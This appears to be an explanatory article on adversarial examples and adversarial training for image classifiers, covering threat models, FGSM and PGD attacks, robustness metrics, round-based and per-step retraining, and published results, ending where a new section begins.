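# Iterative adversarial training: retraining classifiers on adversarial examples and measuring the robustness gained

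## Adversarial examples and how robustness is counted

Iterative adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning classifiers harder to fool. A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label an image of a handwritten digit as one of the digits 0 to 9. The defender generates inputs that the classifier gets wrong, trains the classifier to label them correctly, and repeats the process. Most of the research concerns neural networks that classify images, and much of the difficulty is in determining whether the training has worked.

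An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it, although its correct label has not changed. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They altered photographs almost invisibly and got a well-known image classifier to label all of them as ostriches. Random noise is far less effective. In their experiments on handwritten digits, classifiers still labeled about half the digits correctly when noise made them hardly readable, but labeled none correctly after adversarial changes about a sixteenth as strong.

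### What the attacker may change

A claim that a classifier is robust means little without a threat model, which states what the classifier is robust against. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide threat models into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and argue that without one a defence is either impossible or trivial to refute.

An attacker may aim for any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). The attacker's capability is usually defined by a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make to the input. The size of the change is usually measured by one of three norms.

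- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. It puts no limit on how many pixels change.
- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two images, the square root of the summed squared changes.
- The ℓ0 norm is the number of pixels that change, by whatever amount.

On a greyscale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), brightening 100 pixels by 0.1 each is a change of size 0.1 in ℓ∞, 1 in ℓ2 and 100 in ℓ0.

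All three norms are rough stand-ins for "looks the same to a person", and real attackers don't have to stay within limits set by any of them. Carlini and colleagues concede this but argue that a classifier that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too, so the bounded problem is a reasonable one to solve first.

Four image datasets supply most of the results in the field. Each has a customary ℓ∞ budget.

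| Dataset | Content | Image size | Numbers per image | Classes | Usual ℓ∞ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, greyscale | 28 × 28 | 784 | 10 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 10 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | small colour photographs | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 100 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | large colour photographs | usually cropped to 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 1,000 | 4/255 |

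The fractions reflect how computers store images, with each pixel value a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets every value change by at most 8. Papers write the same budget in different ways, which makes them harder to compare. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gives its CIFAR-10 budget as ε = 8, while *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives practically the same budget as 0.031. The MNIST budget is nearly ten times as large as the CIFAR-10 one, which is tolerable only because almost every MNIST pixel is plain ink or plain background. Even the MNIST budget has a limit, because an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, as Mądry and colleagues point out.

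### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the model's architecture, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and full knowledge of any defence, all of which a black-box attacker lacks. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) groups black-box attackers by the access they do have. Some can query the model and read its output probabilities, some see only the label it returns, and some cannot use the model's answers and must build a substitute model.

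The substitute works because of transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made against one model to fool another. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer on MNIST. Examples made against a network with two layers of 200 units also fooled a network with two layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time, and examples made in the other direction succeeded 6.6% of the time. Random noise with a larger standard deviation than either set of changes fooled neither network. Transfer therefore works only some of the time, and how often depends heavily on which model the attacker starts from.

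Attacks transferred from another network are therefore a weak test of a defence. Mądry and colleagues ran one attack against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy was 50.0% on examples computed on the network itself, 64.2% on examples from an independently trained copy, and 86.0% on examples from a copy trained only on ordinary images. Someone who ran only the last test would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, following the principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public.

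### One step up the loss, or many

Training a network adjusts its weights to lower a loss, which measures how far the network's output is from the correct label. An attacker can use the same method to raise the loss by holding the weights fixed and adjusting the input. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for every pixel, how fast the loss rises or falls as that pixel's value increases.

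Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and L the loss. The sign function keeps only the sign of the gradient for each pixel, plus or minus, and the attack moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction.

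A classifier with three inputs shows why this is a sensible move. Let its weights be (2, −1, 1), and let it answer "A" when the weighted sum of the inputs is positive and "B" when it is negative. The input (0.5, 0.3, 0.1) has a score of 2 × 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8, so the answer is A, which we take to be correct. An attacker with ε = 0.25 wants the score as low as possible. The best use of each input is to move it by 0.25 against the sign of its weight: the first goes down, the second up, the third down. These moves lower the score by 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The total is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.25 × 4 = 1, and the score drops from 0.8 to −0.2. The label flips to B. (The altered input is (0.25, 0.55, −0.15). If the values have to stay between 0 and 1, as pixel values do, the third stops at 0 and the score ends at −0.05, which is still B.)

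With n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, the same attack shifts the score by ε · m · n. The shift grows with the number of pixels even though the limit on each pixel's change stays the same. If the classifier had 784 inputs, one for each pixel of an MNIST image, with the same average absolute weight and the same score of 0.8, moving each pixel by about 0.0008, or a fifth of one brightness step, would bring the score to zero. This comparison somewhat overstates the attacker's advantage, since a wider classifier would usually produce larger scores too. But the positive and negative contributions to a clean score partly cancel, while the attacker's contributions all push the score in the same direction. The effects of random noise also partly cancel. If the weights are of similar size, randomly adding or subtracting ε at each pixel typically shifts the score by about ε · m · √n, which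 for 784 pixels is 1/28 of the attack's shift.

For linear models the argument is exact, and the effect is large in practice. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on the original images to 99% after FGSM with ε = 0.25.

They went on to argue that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they behave too linearly. The evidence is mixed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path to an FGSM image crosses many separate linear pieces of the network, which contradicts the assumption of a single linear region around each input. But in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line between images and their adversarial versions and found that the score of the wrong class changed almost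 linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. Both can be true, since many short linear pieces can add up to something close to a straight line. The linear account probably gives a good intuition for why small changes add up, but doesn't describe the exact shape of a deep network well.

Where the loss does curve, one large step can overshoot or head the wrong way. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

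xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)))

The attack starts from a random point within the budget around the original image. At each step it moves every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then returns the result to the allowed region; for an ℓ∞ budget, it resets any pixel that is more than ε from its original value to the nearest permitted value. Implementations also keep pixels between 0 and 1. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3, and in training on CIFAR-10 they used 7 steps of 2 within a budget of 8. In both cases the steps add up to more than the budget, so the attack can reach the edge of the region and still change direction.

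The extra steps matter. The hardened CIFAR-10 network kept 56.1% accuracy against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

FGSM and PGD fix the budget and try to maximise the loss within it. Other attacks search for the smallest change that succeeds. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier return a chosen wrong label. It minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that falls to zero once that label has the highest score. DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) looks for the smallest ℓ2 change that alters the model's prediction. It repeatedly approximates the network as linear and steps to the nearest boundary between classes.

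The word "iterative" describes both attacks and defences. An iterative attack, such as PGD, takes many steps to make one adversarial example. An iterative defence repeatedly generates adversarial examples and trains on them. *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Khalil and Khreishah, 2020) uses "iterative adversarial training" to mean training on examples from a multi-step attack. The repeated cycle of generation and training is the more literal sense, and the one that matters for a defender planning a training run. Either the attack or the defence can be iterative without the other. For example, Goodfellow and colleagues used one-step FGSM to regenerate their adversarial examples throughout training.

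Adversarial training methods differ in how often the defender generates new examples. In round-based retraining, the defender generates a batch of adversarial examples against a fully trained model, retrains on those examples, and repeats the process. In per-step adversarial training, the defender generates new examples against the current model at every weight update.

### Accuracy under attack, and out of how many

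Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under every one of the strongest attacks tried within the budget. If a classifier labels all of 100 images correctly, and two attacks each fool it on a different 30, its robust accuracy is 40%, although testing with either attack alone would give 70%.

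Robust accuracy measured this way is an upper bound, because a stronger attack might fool the classifier on more inputs. *RobustBench* (2020), which introduced a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, contrasts it with the lower bounds from certified methods. These methods prove that no permitted change can flip a label, but they often underestimate robustness by a wide margin.

The upper bound can also be far above the true robust accuracy. One cause is gradient masking, where a model's gradients mislead attacks, so the attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist nearby. A classifier with masked gradients can show high robust accuracy against PGD and still be easy to fool by other means, so careful evaluations check for gradient masking.

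Many papers report failures instead of successes, using rates with different denominators. The adversarial error rate is the share of attacked inputs that the classifier gets wrong. When every test input counts, it equals 100% minus robust accuracy. The attack success rate, as Dong and colleagues define it for untargeted attacks, excludes inputs that the classifier got wrong before the attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under the twenty-step attack. For 10,000 test images, these figures give the following results, assuming that the attack did not correct any image the network already had wrong.

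| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 8,730 of 10,000 | 87.3% |
| Robust accuracy | 4,580 of 10,000 | 45.8% |
| Adversarial error rate, all test images | 5,420 of 10,000 | 54.2% |
| Attack success rate, images first labelled correctly | 4,150 of 8,730 | 47.5% |

The same network and attack thus yield a failure rate of either 54.2% or 47.5%. Subtracting the attack success rate of 47.5% from 100% gives a robust accuracy of 52.5%, which is nearly seven points too high. This subtraction is reliable only when clean accuracy is 100%.

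There is a good reason to leave out the initial errors. Robust accuracy reflects both a model's resistance to attack and its clean accuracy, which varies between models, so *RobustBlack* (2024) uses attack success rate instead. But attack success rate can favour a less accurate model, because it ignores inputs the model already misclassifies. For example, a classifier with 50% clean accuracy and 45% robust accuracy is worse than the CIFAR-10 network on both measures, yet the attack success rate against it is only 10%. For comparing defences, robust accuracy over all test inputs, reported with clean accuracy, seems much safer.

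For targeted attacks, Dong and colleagues compute the success rate over all test inputs and count only those that receive the chosen wrong label. Many other inputs may therefore be misclassified even when the rate is low. Athalye and colleagues still prefer targeted attacks on ImageNet, where mistaking one breed of dog for another is hardly a meaningful failure.

Finally, each of these numbers applies only to a particular perturbation budget, ε. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) describe RobustBench as the common benchmark. It ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, at a single ε for each norm. They recommend plotting robust accuracy against ε instead. Attacks that search for the smallest successful change make this easy, because they estimate the distance at which each input is first misclassified, and robust accuracy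 at ε is the fraction of inputs whose distance is greater than ε. Two classifiers' curves can cross, so their ranking can depend on ε. When the researchers varied the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking, and on ImageNet all ten models moved by at least two places under ℓ∞.

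## Retraining in rounds on newly found adversarial examples

Round-based retraining runs an attack once per round, rather than at every weight update, to collect training data. The attack can therefore be slow, and the existing training code needs hardly any change. The drawback is that each round's adversarial examples reflect the weaknesses of a model that retraining is about to replace.

### The procedure

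1. Train a classifier on clean images and record its clean accuracy. A defender who already has a working model can start from that one.

2. Attack the finished model, starting from training images so that the test images stay unseen. A single attack is cheaper than several, but the protection may not carry over to others. Vijaykeerthy, Suri and colleagues (2018), in *Hardening Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Model Cascades*, trained an MNIST network against FGSM alone. Its error under FGSM was 5.5%, against 85.4% for an undefended network, but it still mislabelled 65.9% of images under PGD. The strength of the attack matters too. *Evaluation of GAN-Based Model for Adversarial Training* recommends multi-step attacks, because the model's final robustness depends on how well the attack finds the worst inputs.

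3. Label the adversarial examples. The simplest choice is a hard label, which puts all the probability on the original image's class. This is correct as long as the budget is small enough that a person would still give the same answer. A soft label puts most of the probability on that class and spreads the rest over the others. Chen and Lee (2021), in *LTD*, blame hard labels for part of the gap between clean and robust accuracy. Some images are ambiguous, they argue, and a label with no room for doubt can steer training towards a poor solution. A third option is an extra output class for adversarial inputs. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) showed that statistical tests can tell adversarial examples from ordinary data, so such a class has something to learn. But a classifier that answers "adversarial" has still not read the digit, and an attacker who knows about the extra class can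 search for inputs that avoid it.

4. Mix the adversarial examples with clean images, which help to preserve clean accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the two equally and saw no need to try other ratios. The defender must also decide whether to keep examples from earlier rounds. Keeping them guards against forgetting, in which a network loses its resistance to old attacks while it learns to resist new ones. Discarding them keeps the dataset small and concentrates training on current weaknesses. Vijaykeerthy and colleagues compromised: they altered 80% of the data with the newest attack and 20% with the earlier ones.

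5. Retrain, either from scratch or from the current weights. Continuing is faster and keeps what earlier rounds achieved. When Vijaykeerthy and colleagues instead restarted every stage from the original undefended model, they found the performance "dismal". Their stages concentrate on one attack at a time, though, so a restart throws away most of the protection against the others. A defender who keeps all the old examples would probably lose much less.

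6. Attack the retrained model afresh, starting from images that no round has used for training. Record the error on these new examples separately from the error on the stored ones.

7. Decide whether to stop. A fixed number of rounds is easy to budget for, but it makes more sense to stop when the error on fresh adversarial examples, made from validation images, no longer falls. Clean error is a poor guide. Goodfellow and colleagues saw it level off while the error on adversarial validation examples was still changing, so they used the adversarial error to decide when to stop.

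### Early experiments

The idea dates from the paper that introduced the term "adversarial example". In it, Szegedy and colleagues kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced some of them with new ones, and mixed the pool into the training data. The benefit they reported was better accuracy on ordinary test images. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, nobody showed at the time that this improved on dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units during training. It was hard to experiment widely because each example needed a computationally heavy optimisation.

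Goodfellow and colleagues removed most of that cost by using FGSM. They trained on the average of two losses, one on the clean image and one on its FGSM version:

½ L(θ, x, y) + ½ L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)), y)

They recomputed the second term with the current weights throughout training, so this was already per-step adversarial training. On MNIST, it reduced the clean error of a network with dropout from 0.94% to 0.84%. It also reduced the error of a larger network, which had overfitted without adversarial training, from 1.14% to an average of 0.782%.

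The effect on adversarial error was much larger. With ε = 0.25, error under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Adding random noise of the same maximum size to the training images did little, and two control networks trained this way still had errors of 86.2% and 90.4%.

The researchers also tested each network on examples made against the other.

| Examples made against | Error of the original network | Error of the adversarially trained network |
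|---|---|---|
| the original network | 89.4% | 19.6% |
| the adversarially trained network | 40.9% | 17.9% |

The second column of errors is an early comparison of old and fresh adversarial examples. Fresh examples fooled the trained network slightly less often than old ones. An attacker who can see a network's gradients should do at least as well as one who works from a different network, so gradient masking is a likely reason for this result. Later results fit this explanation. *Towards Adversarial Robustness for Multi-Mode Data through Metric Learning* reports that FGSM-based training failed against stronger attacks, including one that takes a random step before FGSM and one that takes several gradient steps. The trained network's average confidence on the adversarial examples it mislabelled was 81.4%, so a defender could not have relied on low confidence to reveal the errors.

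Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, put the method on a firmer theoretical footing. They drew on robust optimisation, which looks for solutions that hold up under the worst permitted change to the data. The defender's problem becomes

min over θ of Σᵢ max L(θ, x̃ᵢ, yᵢ)

where the maximum runs over all the inputs x̃ᵢ that the budget allows around training image i. Finding the exact maximum is intractable. They therefore alternate one step that raises the loss by changing the images with one step that lowers it by changing the weights. This roughly doubles the training time. Like Goodfellow and colleagues, they make new examples at every update, but they never train on the unaltered images.

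Shaham and colleagues report that the trained network resisted existing adversarial examples better and that new ones were harder to make. A network can easily show the first improvement without the second. They also cite an experiment on music data in which adding adversarial examples to the training set did not improve resistance at all.

### Old and fresh adversarial examples

When retraining in rounds fails, the model typically labels its stored adversarial examples correctly, but an attacker can still find new ones almost as easily as before. Even the three-input classifier from the explanation of FGSM can fail this way.

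The classifier's weights were (2, −1, 1). With ε = 0.25, the attack changed the input from (0.5, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.25, 0.55, −0.15), which lowered the score to −0.2 and changed the label from A, the correct answer, to B. If retraining on this example changes the third weight from 1 to −1, the stored example scores 0.5 − 0.55 + 0.15 = 0.1 and the clean input scores 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.6, so both get the correct label. But a new attack only has to move the third input up instead of down. It produces (0.25, 0.55, 0.35), which scores 0.5 − 0.55 − 0.35 = −0.4, even lower than the −0.2 from the first attack.

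Retraining corrects the classifier's error on one adversarial example, but the attacker can still shift the score by as much as before. The maximum shift is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and it equals 1 both before and after retraining. With weights of (2, 0, 0), the clean input would score 1 and the attacker could lower that score by at most 0.5, so no permitted change could flip the label.

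For a linear classifier, the defender can train for this directly, because the worst case has a formula. In the version that Goodfellow and colleagues give for logistic regression, the loss is essentially

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w · x + b)))

where y is +1 or −1, w holds the weights, ‖w‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values and b is a constant. Minimising it trains against every permitted change at once. Deep networks have no such simple formula, so the defender has to work from examples. A stored set contains only a few of the directions in which an attacker could move each image.

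The following figures are invented to show what the failure looks like over three rounds.

| Stage (invented figures) | Error on stored examples | Error on fresh examples |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | none stored yet | 96% |
| After round 1 | 3% | 91% |
| After round 2 | 4% | 84% |
| After round 3 | 5% | 79% |

A defender who tested only on stored adversarial examples would report 95% robust accuracy after the third round, but the real figure is at most 21%. The rounds have reduced error on newly found examples by 17 points, but accuracy on the stored examples doesn't reflect that improvement.

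Testing an adversarially trained network and a normally trained one on examples made against a third network treats the two evenly, but it measures only their resistance to transferred examples. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) describes an MNIST network whose developers ran PGD on a random half of the training images after every epoch and mixed the results with the rest. On adversarial examples made against a different network, its accuracy was 82.66%, compared with 23.66% for a normally trained network.

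### One attack after another

Vijaykeerthy and colleagues organise the rounds by attack and call the method adversarial model cascades. Each stage starts from the previous stage's weights and trains mainly on a new attack, while the 20% share of older attacks limits forgetting. The order is FGSM, virtual adversarial perturbations (VAP), elastic adversarial perturbations (EAP) and PGD. VAP moves the input in the direction that most disturbs the predicted probabilities. EAP searches for a successful change while penalising a mixture of its ℓ1 size (the sum of the absolute changes) and its ℓ2 size. Going from weaker to stronger attacks produced more robust models than the reverse order.

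The table shows error rates against an attacker with full access to the model. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers. In the rows marked "specialist", each figure comes from a different network, trained only against the attack in that column.

| Dataset | Model | FGSM | VAP | EAP | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | undefended | 85.4% | 69.3% | 86.6% | 88.9% |
| MNIST | specialist | 5.5% | 19.6% | 15.4% | 4.4% |
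| MNIST | cascade | 5.1% | 3.2% | 8.4% | 3.1% |
| SVHN | undefended | 75.7% | 34.6% | 95.0% | 97.6% |
| SVHN | specialist | 2.7% | 15.8% | 8.4% | 29.3% |
| SVHN | cascade | 2.4% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 25.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | undefended | 86.2% | 94.4% | 94.4% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | specialist | 12.0% | 13.0% | 30.1% | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | cascade | 10.6% | 11.0% | 23.9% | 62.5% |

One cascade network thus does better than each of the four specialists on that specialist's own attack. The advantage is large on MNIST under VAP but only one point on CIFAR-10 under PGD, where the cascade still gets most images wrong. Reporting each attack separately also makes the cascade look a little better than robust accuracy would. On MNIST, the share of images it misclassifies under at least one of the four attacks must lie between 8.4% and 19.8%, depending on how much the errors overlap.

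A more serious problem is that the low PGD errors on MNIST are poor evidence of robustness. The paper lists a budget of 0.1 for FGSM and 0.3 for PGD, yet the PGD specialist has an error of 31.6% under FGSM and only 4.4% under PGD. Any change FGSM can make within 0.1 is also allowed within 0.3, so if the listed settings apply, the specialist's true error at 0.3 is at least about 31.6%, and PGD must have missed most of the adversarial examples. The cascade shows the same contradiction on a smaller scale, with an error of 5.1% under FGSM and 3.1% under PGD.

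Doubling the number of search steps in EAP also raised the cascade's error from 8.4% to 89.7% on MNIST and from 23.9% to 93.9% on CIFAR-10. EAP discourages large changes without forbidding them, so some of the additional successful attacks may have needed larger changes. Even so, the cascade seems mainly to have learned to resist a short search. Its 98.8% error under a stronger PGD attack on MNIST is less informative, because the researchers doubled both the number of steps and the budget, and the new budget of 0.6 is enough to turn any image grey.

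Vijaykeerthy and colleagues also tested whether a cascade resists an attack it has not trained on. They left FGSM out of training, and the resulting networks had FGSM errors of 15.4% on MNIST and 24.7% on CIFAR-10, far below those of the undefended networks. This is a mild test, though, because the cascade had trained on PGD, which repeats the same kind of step as FGSM.

### Looking for examples away from the training images

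Even an effective attack can stop producing useful training examples. In *The Robust Manifold Defense*, Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) found that PGD training on MNIST could reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, while robust accuracy on the test images levelled off at about 90% after 10 to 20 epochs. More attacks on the same images would have improved the network little, so the researchers looked for adversarial examples elsewhere.

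One attack uses a generative network, trained on MNIST, that turns a short list of numbers called a latent code into an image of a digit. The attack searches for two codes whose images are nearly identical but get different outputs from the classifier. The training loss penalises the classifier for this difference in outputs, so the images need no labels and don't have to come from the training set.

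The procedure starts with a classifier already given PGD training with an ℓ2 budget of 1.5. The defender finds 50 pairs, takes one gradient step to bring the classifier's two outputs for each pair closer together, runs PGD training for five more epochs, and repeats. After about ten repetitions, accuracy had risen from 89.93% to 96.26% under 40-step PGD, and was 96.25% under 100-step PGD. These tests used ordinary MNIST test images, so they measure more than resistance to the generator's own images.

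The two kinds of training have to be balanced. Jalal and colleagues warn that too many generated pairs can make the classifier overfit to artefacts of the generator until it does no better than chance. They tried three, five and eight epochs of PGD training between attacks, and five worked best.

A gain of more than six points from about ten gradient steps on generated pairs is surprising. Jalal and colleagues suggest that each step moves the classifier out of a solution where training had settled, and that further PGD training then finds a better one. This is possible, but the evaluation uses only PGD attacks, so it can't rule out gradient masking. The results at a larger budget add to the doubt. When the ℓ2 budget rises from 1.5 to 2.5, the original network's accuracy drops from 89.93% to 76.09%, while the retrained network's drops only to 95.21%, although neither was trained at the larger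 budget. A defender who sees such a small drop should try attacks that don't rely on gradients before trusting the result.

The same paper tested a gender classifier on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. Before adversarial training, the classifier gave different labels to the two members of 57% of the valid pairs found by the pair-finding attack. After training, it still did so for 22% of the valid pairs from a fresh run of the attack.

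### Several attacks, added noise and a second look at the input

Lin, Njilla and Xiong (2022), in *Secure machine learning against adversarial samples at test time*, combine many of these options in one defence. They repeatedly retrain a network on images with added Gaussian noise and on adversarial examples from PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. They also use soft labels and an extra class for adversarial inputs. At test time, the defence acts as a small ensemble by comparing the network's outputs for the input with and without added noise.

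Because DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, their examples tend to lie just across the boundary between two classes, while PGD's can lie further beyond it. Training on both kinds covers more of the space around each image. Training on noise images alone is a weak defence, as the controls in the FGSM experiment showed, but the network needs to handle noise if it will receive noisy inputs in use. The comparison at test time is most likely to help against the smallest changes. If an adversarial example is only just across a boundary, a little noise may push it back, and the two outputs will then differ.

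Lin and colleagues' main result is an average clean accuracy of 99%, measured on the standard test set. This suggests that the retraining did little damage to ordinary performance, but it doesn't measure resistance to any attack. On MNIST, the undefended network of Vijaykeerthy and colleagues also had a clean accuracy of about 99%, yet FGSM fooled it on 85.4% of images.

Lin and colleagues report greater robustness against FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. Three of these attacks also supplied the training examples. All four are standard attacks on a single classifier, and none is adapted to the noise and comparison step. An adaptive attack would look for an input that gets the same wrong label in both views, and would average its gradients over many noise samples so that no single sample could spoil the result.

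Jalal and colleagues used this kind of averaging, together with a search over latent codes, against Defense-GAN, which uses a partly random process to replace each input with the closest image that a generative network can produce. Defense-GAN's developers had claimed 96% accuracy under attack, and an earlier attack had reduced it to 55%. The adapted attack, which averaged over 100 noise samples at each step, reduced it to 3% within the same budget. Until someone tests the noise and comparison step with a similar attack, its results apply only to attackers who don't know about it.

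The engineering may be the most reusable part of the work. Generating adversarial examples takes much of the time in round-based retraining, and how much the hardware helps depends on the attack. Lin and colleagues found that the Carlini–Wagner attack could use a graphics processor (GPU) to produce examples faster than the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD. In their system, several processors keep producing adversarial examples during retraining, switching to a new model whenever one is ready. GPUs do this work more efficiently, but ordinary processors can store more images. Lin and colleagues also found that validation loss hardly fell after the third epoch, so they recommend stopping there to prevent overfitting.

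Running the two processes in parallel saves time, but each new model trains on examples that fooled its predecessor, because the processors are still attacking that model while the new one trains. Shorter rounds make the examples less outdated. If a round is only a single weight update, and the defender generates the examples just before it, the examples target the current model and the method becomes per-step adversarial training.

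## Attacking the model at every training step

Per-step adversarial training became the standard defence after Mądry and colleagues showed in 2017 that it could produce networks that withstand many-step attacks. They stated the defender's aim as a single optimisation problem:

min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

As before, θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and L for the loss. The attacker adds the change δ to the image, and S is the set of changes the threat model allows. E is the average over the images and labels the classifier might receive. The attacker looks for the allowed change with the highest loss (the inner maximum), while the defender looks for weights that make this highest loss as low as possible on average (the outer minimum).

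Shaham and colleagues had already proposed this objective, using the training images in place of all possible images. They took a single step towards the inner maximum, whereas Mądry and colleagues used PGD and gathered evidence that it gets close to that maximum. A full solution would provide a guarantee, because if the highest loss within the budget is near zero, no allowed change can fool the network. Training against an attack doesn't provide that guarantee, because an attack only gives a lower bound on the highest loss.

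### The training loop

1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each image, with a random start, the chosen number of steps and a projection after each step.
3. Hold the attacked images fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and update the weights as in ordinary training.
4. Discard the attacked images and take the next batch.

Mądry and colleagues train only on the attacked images. They use one random start per image because the same image gets a new start in the next epoch (pass through the training data).

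In an attack with ε = 8/255 and steps of 2/255, suppose the random start puts a pixel 3/255 above its original value and the gradient is positive at every step. The pixel moves to +5/255 and then +7/255. The third step would take it to +9/255, so projection stops it at +8/255. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign, which would move it back to +6/255. If the original value was 250/255, the pixel can only rise by 5/255 before it is fully white. A pixel that starts at −8/255 needs eight steps to reach +8/255, so an attack with seven steps leaves it at +6/255.

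### Why the attacked image gives a usable gradient

The worst-case image depends on the weights, so it changes whenever they do. Step 3 nevertheless treats the attacked image as ordinary data. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation. If a single δ gives the highest loss, the gradient of that highest loss with respect to the weights equals the ordinary gradient with δ held fixed at that value.

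The three-input classifier from earlier illustrates the theorem. Its weights w were (2, −1, 1), its input x was (0.5, 0.3, 0.1) and ε was 0.25. The lowest score an attacker can reach is w · x − ε‖w‖₁. Its gradient with respect to the weights is x − ε · sign(w), or (0.25, 0.55, −0.15), which is the attacked input. Differentiating the score at the attacked input, with that input held fixed, gives the same gradient.

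The theorem assumes that the loss is smooth in the weights and that the attack finds the true maximum. But the networks' units have kinks where the slope jumps, and PGD finds only a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues reply that training practically never lands exactly on a kink. They also point out that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region, so the update still lowers the loss at that adversarial example.

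That second reply is weak on its own, since lowering the loss at one adversarial example can leave it unchanged at others nearby, as happened when the three-input classifier was retrained. The argument therefore depends on an experiment in which the researchers ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for several test images. The resulting maxima were far apart, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. Any one of them is therefore a fair substitute for the worst case, at least among the maxima that gradient methods can find. The researchers accept that isolated higher maxima may exist.

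### The results of 2017

Mądry and colleagues used a network with two convolutional layers on MNIST. With ordinary training, it reached 99.2% accuracy on clean images and 6.4% under FGSM. PGD training at ε = 0.3 gave the following accuracies at the same ε.

| Attack on the MNIST network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 91.8% |
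| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |
| PGD on the Carlini–Wagner loss, 40 steps | 94.0% |
| Strongest attack transferred from another network | 95.4% |

Every increase in effort lowered the accuracy a little, so 89.3% is an upper bound, and a better attack could well lower it. Using twenty starts reduced accuracy more than adding 60 steps did, which suggests that for a few images the local maxima differ enough to affect whether the attack succeeds. Some of the robustness also comes from the network learning to threshold pixels, which suits MNIST in particular.

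The network's accuracy was equal or higher at budgets smaller than the one in training, but fell sharply soon after the budget passed 0.3.

For CIFAR-10, the researchers trained a standard network and a version with layers ten times as wide. The budget was 8/255 throughout.

| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
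| Standard | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Standard | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide | ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

With PGD training, the extra width added 7.9 points of clean accuracy but only 2.1 points under the strongest attack. With ordinary training, it added 2.5 points of clean accuracy. A robust network needs more capacity because its boundaries have to avoid a whole box around each image, which makes them more complicated than boundaries that only separate the images. On MNIST, very small networks gave every image the same label after PGD training, although ordinary training made them accurate.

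### Why training on one-step attacks fails

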